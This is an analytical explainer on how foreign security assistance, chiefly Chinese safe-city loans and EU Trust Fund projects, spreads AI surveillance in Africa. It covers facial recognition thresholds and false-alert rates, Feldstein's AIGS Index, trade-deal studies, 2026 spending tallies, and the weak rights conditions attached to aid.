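# Foreign security assistance and the spread of AI surveillance: donor-funded biometrics, Chinese safe cities and the effect of aid conditions

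## Security assistance, AI surveillance and aid conditions

Security assistance is equipment, money, training or advice that one state or international body gives to another's police, border, intelligence or military services. Subsidised loans for such equipment also count, because a loan below the market rate is partly a gift. Some of this assistance pays for AI surveillance, which uses software to recognise or sort the people being monitored, such as by picking a face out of a crowd or reading every number plate that passes a junction. The suppliers include China, the United States, the European Union and South Korea. Some attach conditions to their help, and a few of those conditions concern how the police may use what they receive.

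In June 2016 Côte d'Ivoire signed for a $57.1 million credit from China Eximbank, the Chinese state's export-import bank, to help pay for a Huawei camera network in Abidjan, its largest city. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $57.1 million preferential buyer's credit for Phase 1*, an entry in a research database of Chinese lending, lists 1,000 cameras and 270 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, with completion in February 2021, nearly two years late. The United States gives partner governments a border-control system called PISCES, which checks travellers' passports and biometric data against lists of suspects. Unlike Côte d'Ivoire, these governments have no lender to repay, but the United States wants the system there to catch terrorists on the move.

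### How a safe city works

The Abidjan network is what sellers call a safe city, a package of networked street cameras, analysis software and a police command centre. Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese firms sell most of them. At least 26 African countries have one running, planned or stalled, according to Shinn's *Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (2026). The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, puts spending in the 11 countries it studied at $2 billion or more, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Packages vary, but Huawei's own descriptions include face and plate recognition, crowd monitoring, noise detection, abandoned object detection and social media monitoring, according to *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

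A face goes through the system like this:

1. A camera films the street and sends the video by fibre, microwave or mobile network to a data centre.
2. Software finds the faces in the video and turns each one into a numerical template, a string of numbers computed so that two pictures of the same person give similar strings.
3. The software compares the template with those of everyone on a watchlist, which the police have compiled beforehand from whatever photographs they hold, and gives each pair a similarity score.
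4. If the best score reaches a set level, the match threshold, the system raises an alert and shows the street picture beside the one on file.
5. An operator in the command centre looks at both pictures and decides whether to send a patrol.

Number plates take a shorter route, since the software only has to read characters and look them up.

Ghana's surveillance network shows how large these systems can be. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $199.4 million preferential buyer’s credit for Phase 2* lists 8,400 cameras, plate readers at 50 checkpoints, 5,400 handsets and a second data centre in Kumasi. It also lists 26 smaller command centres for separate security agencies, so the police are not the only ones monitoring the network.

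Police can also search stored footage after a crime. According to the British government's summary of *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025), UK forces run about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody pictures. A trained operator checks the results by eye, and an investigator then looks for other evidence before acting, though the software requires neither step.

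### Match thresholds and false alerts

Two pictures of the same person never produce quite the same template, so someone has to set a threshold for how similar two templates must be to count as a match. POST, the British parliament's research office, notes that police can adjust this threshold, usually a number between 0 and 1, according to how much accuracy they need. Raising it reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but means that police miss more wanted people.

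The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures the trade-off between recognising more people on a watchlist and raising more false alerts. The test used video of 401 actors and police cadets who walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in all. At a match threshold of 55 out of 100, the software recognised 89 per cent of the listed people, and at 45 it recognised 94 per cent. With a watchlist of 18,000 pictures, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 unlisted passers-by at 55, and one for every 830 at 45.

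Those rates sound tiny. Now suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera in a day and that 20 of them are on the list.

| Threshold | Listed people flagged | Unlisted people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 | 18 | 18 | about half |
| 45 | 19 | 120 | about one in seven |

Lowering the threshold finds one more wanted person but also flags about a hundred more people who are not wanted. If only two listed people had passed the cameras, roughly nine in ten alerts would be wrong even at the stricter setting. In a similar case, British Transport Police cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology.

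False alerts also become more likely as the watchlist grows. NIST, the American standards institute, explains that with most search software a false alert occurs if any comparison reaches the threshold. If one comparison goes wrong with probability p, a list of N pictures produces a false alert with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when p is very small. The laboratory's rate of 1 in 5,700 implies a p of about one in a hundred million, because the software makes 18,000 comparisons per face. With a million pictures on the list, it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in a hundred.

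The laboratory's estimates rest on few events. At a threshold of 55, it counted seven false alerts, on three people, using a list of 180,000 pictures, and then divided by ten. Results on the street can be much better. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that London's Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The force uses a different product with a different scale, and Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows that it kept to a threshold of 0.64 and mostly used lists of 17,000 to 18,700 pictures. A force that chose a looser threshold or a longer list would get more false alerts from the same software.

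Roberts (2023), in *Safety and regulating risks*, argues that false matches disproportionately affect people with black or brown skin. The laboratory's data support this at low thresholds. At a threshold of 45, with the full list of 180,000, the false alert rate was 5 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. At 55 there were too few false alerts to tell. The rate for all Black participants at 45 was about three times the average, so a figure from a mixed London sample probably understates the false alert rate in an African city using the same software. Huawei's software may do better or worse, as the laboratory tested only Corsight's.

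### Which tools use AI

Face recognition, plate recognition and predictive policing all use AI. Predictive policing software analyses past crime records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Other equipment mainly supplies these tools with data or is used alongside them. Cameras capture faces, and identity databases can supply the matching names and addresses. Interception equipment gives the police access to a person's calls and location. Phone extraction tools, such as Cellebrite's UFED, unlock seized phones and copy their contents.

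Roberts uses a broader definition, counting internet and phone interception, social media monitoring and biometric identity systems as AI-enabled, along with safe cities. Identity databases are a borderline case because they store fingerprints, face images or iris scans, but the software that searches them does the same work as step 3 above. A donor that pays for a national register can truthfully say it supplied no cameras, but the register may still provide the photographs used by someone else's camera system.

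### How the equipment changes hands

The simplest transfer is a grant, in which the donor buys the equipment or pays a contractor and the recipient repays nothing. The EU Trust Fund for Africa, for example, paid for biometric identity projects in West Africa.

A tied loan is one that the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country. The researchers' typical example, reported by the news site Semafor, is a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, tied to Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Ghana's loan has the same structure. It covered 85 per cent of a $234.6 million contract with Huawei and a Chinese state-owned engineering company, at a fixed interest rate of 2.5 per cent over 20 years, with a five-year grace period. AidData calculates that the loan's grant element, the share that its soft terms make equivalent to a gift, is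 just under 50 per cent.

In a commercial sale with state credit, a company makes an ordinary sale and a state bank finances the buyer on terms closer to the market's than those of a tied loan. The line between the two is blurred. Ghana signed its contract a year before its loan, so the credit followed the sale there too. In Abidjan, China Eximbank financed the first phase, and Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, financed the next two. Other countries also finance such sales. TXF's *Zambia eyes CCTV project after Kexim loan* (2016) reported that South Korea's export-import bank had agreed to lend Zambia $41.5 million over 25 years for cameras in Lusaka.

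Training can come with equipment or on its own. ADF, the magazine of the US military's Africa Command, quotes a description of the Chinese offer as "complete packages combining loans, infrastructure, training and technical assistance". Training deserves separate attention because it affects police habits directly, while a camera affects them only through the person using it.

Finally, a donor can pay a UN agency to deliver the assistance. The International Organization for Migration, for example, uses donors' money to install MIDAS, its own border system, which records travellers' biometric data. Anyone with a complaint about the system must then go through one more organization to reach the government that paid for it.

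### What suppliers ask in return

Conditionality means making assistance depend on what the recipient does or refrains from doing. Under a prior condition, the recipient must act, typically by passing a law or setting up a regulator, before the donor releases money or equipment. The donor has less leverage once it has released them. A suspension clause lets the donor stop assistance later if the recipient breaks the terms, but it works only while the donor still has something to withhold, such as a second phase, spare parts or software updates.

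End-use monitoring means that the donor checks how the recipient uses equipment after delivery. The US Defense Department does this for weapons it sells to other governments. It works better for rifles than for software, because an inspector can confirm that every camera is installed and has the right serial number without learning whether the watchlist contains robbers or journalists.

Some assistance carries no conditions, and some carries only commercial ones, which require the recipient to buy from the lender's firms and repay the loan. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* places Chinese finance in the commercial group, since state banks require the use of Chinese suppliers but omit the political conditions "typically attached to Western aid". It adds that subsidies let Huawei and ZTE charge 30 to 40 per cent less than Western rivals, so a government may choose them on price without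 considering conditions.

A lender with only a commercial tie can stop a project. Ghana announced in December 2022 that it was defaulting on most of its foreign debt, and when the repayments stopped in 2023, China Eximbank suspended work on the camera network. The bank acted over missed repayments, but a donor could suspend a project in the same way over human rights.

The word "typically" in the CSIS description should be read with care, because a Western donor may attach many conditions to police equipment, none of them about privacy. It may want tighter border control or shared fingerprints, and a recipient that complies will end up watching more people.

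### What conditions are meant to change

For surveillance, the "governance norms" that researchers and donors discuss are laws, regulators, limits on use and police habits. A law sets out who may collect a face or a fingerprint and for what purpose. A regulator, usually a data protection authority, enforces that law and should be independent of the government it supervises. Morocco shows how much a regulator can matter. Its authority declared a moratorium on facial recognition and called for wider consultation, but the moratorium lapsed. Roberts reports that in August 2022 the state began tendering for a face recognition system at Rabat-Salé airport.

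Limits on use are more detailed and cover who may go on a watchlist, how long the police keep footage and where they set the threshold. British police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 passers-by in most operations. In the worked example, a threshold of 55 meets that standard but 45 does not. Habits are what officers do without enforcement, such as whether they compare the two pictures properly before stopping someone. The Metropolitan Police log is a useful habit because it gives the watchlist size, threshold, false alerts and arrests for each deployment, so outsiders can check the force against its own figures.

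Roberts and fellow researchers studied Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. They found that all five constitutions guarantee privacy, but that it is violated in practice and people have no legal route to appeal against abuse.

Four questions get at what a given piece of help did:

1. What did the recipient get, and who paid? Contracts overstate this. In Ghana the contractors had installed 6,500 cameras at one count, and only a little over 4,000 had power and a connection. CSIS quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who argues that safe cities need so much skilled labour that most African governments cannot reliably use them to subdue their populations.
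2. What did the supplier require in return? The answer has to include requirements that have nothing to do with rights, and purchases from the supplier's own firms.
3. What changed in law and in practice? Dates matter here. Ghana passed its data protection act in 2012, seven years before the loan, so nobody can credit the loan with it. A law that follows a condition is better evidence, though the government might have passed it anyway. As for practice, Ghana's national security minister told parliament that the cameras had helped to solve armed robberies and kidnappings, which may well be true and leaves open whom else the cameras follow.
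4. What did the donor do when people alleged misuse? A donor that has promised to suspend help and carries on after a credible allegation has shown what its condition was worth. Where there are no allegations the evidence is harder to read, because in a country without an independent regulator or a free press, misuse can go on for years before anyone is in a position to allege it.

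## Who supplies surveillance technology, and to which governments

Governments rarely publish what surveillance equipment they buy, so researchers reconstruct the market from newspapers, company announcements and any available public accounts. The best-known attempt is the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, which the political scientist Steven Feldstein compiled at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

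### The AIGS Index

In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) looked for documented government use of AI surveillance in 176 countries, and recorded the types used and the companies that supplied them. With a few volunteers, he searched news reports, company websites, academic papers and the reports of campaign groups, in English and other languages. He ranked the sources by reliability, with major international newspapers first and national media second, and counted a blog post or web article only if several other sources backed it up. He left several countries, including Hungary and Peru, off the list because the evidence was only anecdotal.

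The index covers safe-city platforms, facial recognition and "smart policing", which includes crime prediction software. It leaves out cloud computing and other general technology that these systems run on.

| What Feldstein found in 2019 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Any of the three types | 75 |
| Facial recognition | 64 |
| Safe-city or smart-city platforms | 56 |
| Smart policing | 52 |
| Technology from Chinese firms | 63 |
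| Technology from Huawei | at least 50 |
| Technology from US firms | 32 |
| Technology from NEC, a Japanese firm | 14 |

The supplier counts overlap. If Chinese firms supplied 63 of the 75 governments and US firms 32, at least 20 governments bought from both.

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies, 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of the countries in between. He concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which governments buy it. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had AI surveillance, though those countries also tend to be richer and more technically advanced.

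By 2022 the total had risen to 97 countries, according to Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*. Of these, 52 were democracies by the ratings of V-Dem, a research project that scores political systems, and more than 80 countries in all used Chinese surveillance technology. The rise from 75 to 97 is hard to attribute to growth in sales alone, because the later account lists a fourth type of technology, social media monitoring, and three more years of press coverage would have turned up older systems as well as new ones. Feldstein's 2019 paper found Chinese AI surveillance in 47 of 65 countries and compared this with the 18 of the same 65 found by *Freedom on the Net 2018*, but some of that increase probably also came from a more thorough search.

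### What the index misses

Feldstein recorded whether a country had the technology, but did not score how much it had or how the police used it. His count therefore treats a single pilot project the same as a national network, and does not separate lawful systems from abusive ones. He did this because so little was known about actual use that any score would have been guesswork. His own interviews show that a reported system may do little surveillance. A Thai technology expert told him that a minister had boasted of a smart city in Phuket, but the project turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

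The most detailed criticism came from IPVM, a surveillance industry trade publication, in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*. IPVM argued that the index undercounts cheap cameras and that its total of 75 countries was therefore far too low. It said that Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. Anyone in the United States could buy online the same face recognition model that Hikvision had installed in Xinjiang, the Chinese region known for mass surveillance of Uyghurs.

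IPVM also found errors in the other direction, where some of the evidence for AI surveillance concerned ordinary cameras with no AI. It included case studies from 2009 of basic models that the Swedish firm Axis had installed in China and South Korea, although Feldstein had said his oldest sources dated from 2012. The "key companies" column was weaker still. For China, it listed Axis, which has a negligible presence there, and omitted Megvii, a Chinese face recognition firm that makes almost all its sales in China.

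Feldstein replied that he was looking for government use at scale. He argued that a police force's purchase of a few standalone cameras is little evidence of this, unlike a thousand face recognition cameras wired to a command centre. He added that the index covers more than video. He accepted the specific errors, removed the Axis entries and a Canadian shopping mall from the database, and relabelled the smart-city projects that involved no surveillance.

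Feldstein's reply answers the charge of undercounting countries fairly well, since a camera on sale in a country is not necessarily used by police there. It is less convincing on the ranking of companies. IPVM argues that Huawei and IBM ranked so high because they had documented their city projects better than their rivals, and Feldstein had warned that Huawei might have reason to advertise its capabilities while other firms kept theirs quiet. The figure of 50 countries for Huawei is best read as a count of countries with publicised projects.

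Counts for a single continent vary for similar reasons. The CSIS study of smart cities in Africa listed nine countries with Chinese-backed systems in use. The list omits Nigeria, which the Institute of Development Studies ranks as Africa's largest buyer. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counted 16 governments using Huawei surveillance technology. Shinn's figure of 26 included planned and stalled projects.

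### A database of trade deals

Four economists used Feldstein's bibliography as the starting point for something more ambitious, a database of individual sales. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, which they revised in 2025, collected deals from 2008 to 2021 in three steps:

1. They took the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, used software to pick out the seller, the buyer and the year, and had a research assistant check each one. Only 313 of the sources described an actual deal.
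2. They searched the website of every company that appeared in those sources, along with news about it, and read through 15,351 further documents in the same way. This brought the total to 1,377 deals.
3. They repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a commercial financial database, in case Feldstein had looked mainly at firms with a bad reputation. The final total was 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

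China supplied 250 of the deals and the United States 215. The count includes some private companies as buyers because many such firms work as government contractors. Prices are known for only about one deal in twenty, and among those the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest.

A raw count says little about whether China is unusual, because China exports a lot of everything. So the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technology, such as robotics and genomics, using UN trade statistics for the 100 largest economies. Their basic equation is

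trade = β₀ + β₁ · China + β₂ · AI + β₃ · (China × AI) + controls

The outcome is 1 if an exporter sold a given technology to a given importer and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI, and the controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more likely China is than other exporters to sell surveillance AI to a country, beyond any such difference for other technology. The same design, with the importer's political system in place of China, tests whether countries with some political systems are more likely to buy surveillance AI.

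The economists group autocracies with weak democracies, meaning every country that scores below 7 on Polity, a scale of democracy that runs up to 10. These are the main estimates, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's extra likelihood of exporting surveillance AI | 47 | 3 |
| Autocracies' and weak democracies' extra likelihood of importing it, from any exporter | 3 | 0.7 |
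| The same, when China is the exporter | 22 | 10 |
| The same, when the United States is the exporter | −1.5 | 8 |
| Extra likelihood of a Chinese deal in a year of high unrest | 7 to 10 | 4 to 5 |

China's export advantage is the firmest result. The United States came second, more than ten points behind. One weakness is that the comparison relies on two kinds of record. Customs statistics catch most trade in machinery, but a surveillance deal enters the database only if somebody announced it, so an exporter whose firms like publicity will look stronger than it is. The estimates barely changed when the United States was left out to test whether American firms' reticence about sales to autocracies drove the result. That check does not cover reticent firms in France or Israel.

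Autocracies buy less surveillance AI than mature democracies in raw numbers, so the usual summary of the second finding, that they buy more, needs care. The average mature democracy in the sample made 18.2 purchases, and the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5. Once the economists account for GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies are about 4 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced technology. The gap is 3 points smaller for surveillance AI, which makes them about as likely as mature democracies to import it. This fits well with Feldstein's view that regime type is a poor guide to who buys.

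The average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 purchases from China and 0.8 from American sellers, while the average mature democracy made 1.6 from China and 2.4 from American sellers. The 22-point estimate suggests a Chinese tilt towards less democratic buyers, but with a standard error of 10 the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 2 to 42. Counting only deals from before 2018, when Microsoft became the first large American firm to restrict such sales, lowers the estimate to 17 points with the same standard error, which is too imprecise to rule out zero.

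For the third finding, the economists followed autocracies and weak democracies year by year, measuring unrest with GDELT, a database of political events extracted from news reports. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, the chance of a new Chinese surveillance deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. They found no such rise before the unrest began, and none for American surveillance AI, for other Chinese technology or in mature democracies. This is decent evidence that domestic unrest prompts purchases, though the estimates only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. The measure of unrest also includes investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval, as well as protests and violence. Because the data are yearly, they cannot show whether the protest or the contract came first within a given year.

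### Imports and the decline of institutions

Beraja and colleagues found that, among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in electoral quality between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s. Their index of electoral quality records such things as whether the opposition could run and whether monitors were present.

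The economists suggest that the imports and the decline in electoral quality "may be joint outcomes" of a government's drive for control, and they do not conclude that the cameras caused the decline. A ruler who intends to rig the next election may well buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and the elections would get worse even if the cameras never worked. Two of their other results support this reading. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rise in years of unrest, as one would expect if these governments were strengthening all their means of control at once. And when the economists replaced Chinese surveillance AI with American in their analysis, the decline was about as large, though less precisely estimated, so the link between purchases and decline is evidently not peculiar to Chinese equipment.

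They also report that one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. With so few countries, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in five.

### The 2026 tally for Africa

*Smart city surveillance in Africa*, published by the Institute of Development Studies in March 2026, estimated how much 11 African countries had spent on surveillance technology. Researchers from each country wrote the chapter on it, and the totals are based on public accounts where these exist. The Open Society Foundation funded the work, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The network that produced it includes digital rights activists, who were critical of the technology from the outset.

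The country figures come from Ozibo (2026), *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*. The last column is the cost divided by the number of cameras.

| Country | Cost ($ million) | Smart cameras | Cost per camera ($) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
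| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not known | |
| Algeria | not known | 5,000 | |
| Rwanda | not known | 849 | |

The listed costs add up to $1.93 billion, somewhat less than the headline figure of $2.1 billion. Senegal appears to have paid more than thirty times as much per camera as Egypt, which makes sense only if the sums cover different things, such as fibre, command centres and police radios in one country and little more than cameras in another. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how closely a government watches people.

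The total is almost certainly too low. According to Inter Press Service, the researchers said that governments often keep such spending secret, that the study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries, and that two of the 11 published no figures while the other nine gave incomplete accounts. Ghana, which was not among the 11, would alone add about $410 million from two camera contracts worth $176 million and $234.6 million.

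Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to the South China Morning Post. Ozibo reports that South Korea and Russia supplied three countries each, the United Arab Emirates two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan one each. The published country totals do not show how much each supplier received, although press accounts often describe the whole sum as money for Chinese firms.

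The researchers found little evidence that the systems reduced crime overall, and court records showed few prosecutions that relied on the footage. This doesn't prove that the cameras do nothing, since police can use footage to find a suspect without showing it in court. They also found that none of the 11 countries had a law that adequately limited this kind of surveillance.

### What the records reveal and what they hide

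Contracts that become public can be informative, as in Ghana, where AidData and Roberts traced the camera network separately. Roberts adds that Barclays Bank of Ghana put $35.5 million into the second phase alongside China Eximbank's loan, and his total is within about a million dollars of AidData's. He also reports that the first contract, from 2012, paid for 800 cameras. The second bought more than ten times as many for a third more money, which is a starting point for asking the government about the price of the first.

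A full contract describes only what a government ordered, and most contracts never become public. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts and Oladapo, 2023) found contracts worth billions of dollars in five African countries, which the Institute of Development Studies described as only a fraction of the total. The secrecy extends beyond Africa. Feldstein quotes an Argentine campaigner, Eduardo Ferreyra, who says that governments avoid publishing contract details for new surveillance technology.

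State lending makes it harder to trace how a government chose its supplier. In an ordinary tender, several companies bid and losing bidders can complain, which leaves a public record. A tied loan settles the supplier's nationality before any tender. Mauritius, for instance, took long-term Chinese finance that required it to use Chinese firms, and then engaged Huawei. A list of suppliers would show Huawei as the government's choice but not the loan condition that restricted it. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argues that Chinese offers bundle finance, equipment, installation, training and maintenance, which makes buying easier and gives officials fewer points at which to compare or question the purchase. He cites Kenya as a case where a hurried loan weakened competition.

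Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the 2026 report, says in IPS's *AI* (2026) that parliaments rarely learn how these systems store data or who can access it. A subsidy hidden in the price or the interest rate may not show up. Beraja and colleagues thought it possible that the Chinese government subsidises sales to autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but they could not test this with their data.

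These datasets record suppliers but not whether they asked for a privacy law, a regulator or a limit on use. The AIGS Index gives the country, the type of technology and the companies involved, and the trade database adds the year and sometimes the price. The African tally comes closest because it reviews each country's laws and describes the Chinese loans, but its published totals do not separate loans from a government's own money or link any law to a supplier's demand. AidData's records of Chinese lending give interest rates and repayment terms by project.

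Donated systems are the largest gap in these sources. When the United States gives another country a border system such as PISCES, no company has a sale to announce, and a national fingerprint register funded by the European Union fits none of the index's three categories. Researchers who rely on them will easily find Chinese commercial exports but very few Western donations, so any comparison of the two has to rest on case studies.

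### Does China push the technology, or do governments ask for it?

One explanation for the spread of surveillance technology is that China exports its own system of control, through companies that depend on the state and loans that make the equipment cheap. The other is that governments want the equipment for their own reasons, and China happens to sell it. Which explanation is more accurate depends largely on what those governments would have done without the Chinese offer.

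China may be driving the spread of surveillance technology through loans and marketing. Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not have obtained the technology without soft loans. Jili writes that Chinese officials have promoted a "Digital Silk Road" of technology projects abroad since 2015. Chinese companies also market their systems directly. Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a demonstration system in 2017, and it encouraged Ugandan officials to inspect its cameras in Algiers before Uganda bought its own. Police demand within China also helps companies export. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that firms became more likely to export after winning contracts with Chinese public security agencies, which gave them access to government data for training their software.

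Jili argues that buyers are mainly responding to crime, terrorism, weak police forces and voters who want to see something done. A camera network is affordable, quick to install and visible to the public. An official in Thailand's interior ministry told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask." Governments also buy from companies in several countries. Ethiopia bought tools for hacking into people's computers from a British-German firm, an Israeli one and an Italian one, according to *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa*. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei is building safe cities, a British arms maker supplies mass surveillance systems and NEC sells face recognition cameras. The trade data show purchases rising after unrest, which also suggests demand from buyers.

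In that study, Beraja and colleagues also tested more directly whether China used aid to place surveillance technology, by checking whether countries that received more Chinese aid were more likely to buy it. They found no such pattern. One standard deviation more aid raised the likelihood of a purchase by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 5. The test is rough because it counts all Chinese aid, including hospitals and roads, when the loans that matter are those tied to cameras. With direct financing alone, the estimate rose to 3.6 points with a standard error of 2, weakly suggesting that credit matters.

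Demand for security does not fully explain these purchases either. According to the 2026 tally, Senegal and Zambia invested heavily without facing a serious threat from terrorism or crime, and Mozambique placed cameras where the opposition is strong. Jili accepts that a government may buy a system for legitimate reasons and then use it to watch protests. Demand can therefore reflect the public's fear of crime or terrorism, or a president's fear of opposition, and supplier data do not show which.

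It is also unclear how much of China's surveillance capability foreign buyers receive. Gagliardone (2020) argues that the Chinese system's reputation for sophistication does not match the "chaotic implementation" found in safe-city projects. Feldstein reports that crime in the province around Lahore, Pakistan, rose or stayed flat after the government installed 8,000 cameras in the city in 2016. People he interviewed in the Philippines described the Chinese equipment there as largely security theatre.

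The evidence best supports the view that the effect of Chinese supply depends on the buyer's wealth. Domestic politics seems to decide whether and when a government wants the technology. A rich buyer like Saudi Arabia has many other suppliers, so without the Chinese offer it would buy a different brand of camera. A poorer government may need the Chinese loan to get a network at all. Access to other funding also matters when Western donors attach conditions to their help, since a government that can borrow elsewhere can refuse those conditions.

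Governments can turn down Chinese offers too. Of the five countries in the earlier African study, only Malawi rejected the Chinese safe-city package. Databases of completed deals leave out such rejections, so they cannot show how often governments refuse an offer.

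## The EU Trust Fund for Africa and the missing rights assessments

The EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa paid for several of the donated systems missing from supplier databases. The European Commission set up the fund in October 2015, at the height of that year's migration crisis, and it worked in 26 countries across the Sahel, the Horn of Africa and North Africa. It grew from €1.8 billion to just over €5 billion, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024). The EU's budget and its development fund supplied 88 per cent of the total, and member states, Britain, Norway and Switzerland gave the rest.

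Much of the fund's money went to projects unrelated to police or borders, including job schemes, refugee aid, boreholes and the restoration of a Roman theatre in Libya. But 31 per cent went to what the fund called improved migration management, which covered border guards, help for returning migrants and some identity registers. The fund was meant to carry out a plan that European and African governments had agreed in Valletta in 2015. Privacy International's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman under Article 228 TFEU* (2021), which the London campaign group filed with five other organisations, lists the plan's priorities, including border equipment, intelligence sharing, and civil registers and biometric identification that would make it easier to return irregular migrants.

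Much of the European interest in African fingerprints comes from wanting to return migrants. A government that wants to deport someone without papers usually needs the home country to confirm the person's identity, which officials there can do quickly with a national fingerprint register. The same register may help a child get the birth certificate she needs for school, so a donor can want it for both reasons. The OECD, which sets the rules on what counts as development aid, says donors should not use aid to push their domestic migration agenda. The Commission reported the whole fund as aid, but the auditors found ineligible activities in three of the 16 projects they sampled.

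### How a project won approval

A project went through four stages:

1. Staff at an EU delegation, the equivalent of an embassy, drafted an action document setting out the aims, budget, risks and partners.
2. A quality review group of Commission staff checked the draft against EU values, data protection standards and a principle of doing no harm.
3. The operational committee for the region voted on it. The donors had votes, the Commission chaired, and African governments attended as observers.
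4. The Commission signed a contract with whoever would carry out the work, such as a UN agency or a member state's development agency.

This procedure was designed to be fast. The rules called for a short document, and under Commission guidance one session of the quality review should be enough. Committee members could receive the document as little as five working days before their meeting. The auditors accepted that the fund could adapt to emergencies such as the pandemic better than ordinary EU aid. But a wiretapping centre needs more scrutiny than a borehole, because someone has to read the recipient country's interception law and find out whether its police obey it.

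The quality review may not always have taken place. When the European Court of Auditors asked for the review notes on the 16 sampled projects, the Commission produced them for eight. The auditors found no evidence of any checks on the other eight.

After a vote, the manager had to go back to the committee only for significant changes, such as a budget increase of more than 20 per cent. A change to the rights safeguards did not count as significant. In a border project for Morocco and Tunisia, officials removed the action document's references to a rights-based approach, including plans to help border guards prevent violations, without informing the committee. In 2020 the Commission added €10 million to the Tunisian part for a surveillance system along the whole coast. The contractor cancelled the tender in 2023 after realising that it could not finish before the fund expired.

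### Niger

Niger is on a main route from West Africa to Libya, and large sums of European money went to its security forces to stop migrant smuggling, according to *Niger* by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing. Privacy International reports that the EU Trust Fund for Africa allocated €11.5 million for surveillance drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, citing the action document for a joint investigation team, a police unit set up to pursue smugglers and traffickers. The fund also backed a second team, modelled on the first, to investigate terrorism, according to *ECI CT Niger*, a page by the Spanish cooperation agency FIAP.

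An IMSI catcher identifies the phones in an area by imitating a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and transmit their international mobile subscriber identity (IMSI), a number stored on each SIM card. Police can use it to find a smuggler whose IMSI they know, or to list the phones at a demonstration. The equipment collects the same data in both cases, so only the law and the officers' habits prevent the second use. Most of the Niger equipment is not itself AI surveillance.

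The complainants argued that Niger's interception law lacked basic safeguards and that the equipment came during a crackdown on activists. Their argument was about risk. The €11.5 million was the amount allocated and may differ from what reached Niger.

### Civil registers in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire

A civil register records births, marriages and deaths, and does not need biometrics. A population register identifies living people, increasingly by their fingerprints or faces. Belgium keeps the two separate, and its development agency, Enabel (2026), says it helps partner countries with civil registration but not with biometric identification, to protect fundamental rights.

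The fund's project in Senegal was meant both to strengthen the civil register and to create a national biometric identity file. Its action document, *Programme d'appui au renforcement du système d'information de l'état civil*, gives a budget of €28 million, all from the fund. It lists as partners Civipol, the French interior ministry's technical cooperation company, and Enabel, under its former name, working with the Catholic community of Sant'Egidio. Given its policy, Enabel presumably worked only on civil registration.

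The papers Privacy International obtained describe a mass census to collect personal data, including biometrics, and a merger with the existing identity card and passport databases. They do not specify which biometric data the census would collect. They repeatedly stress including Senegalese people living abroad, the group relevant to migrant returns.

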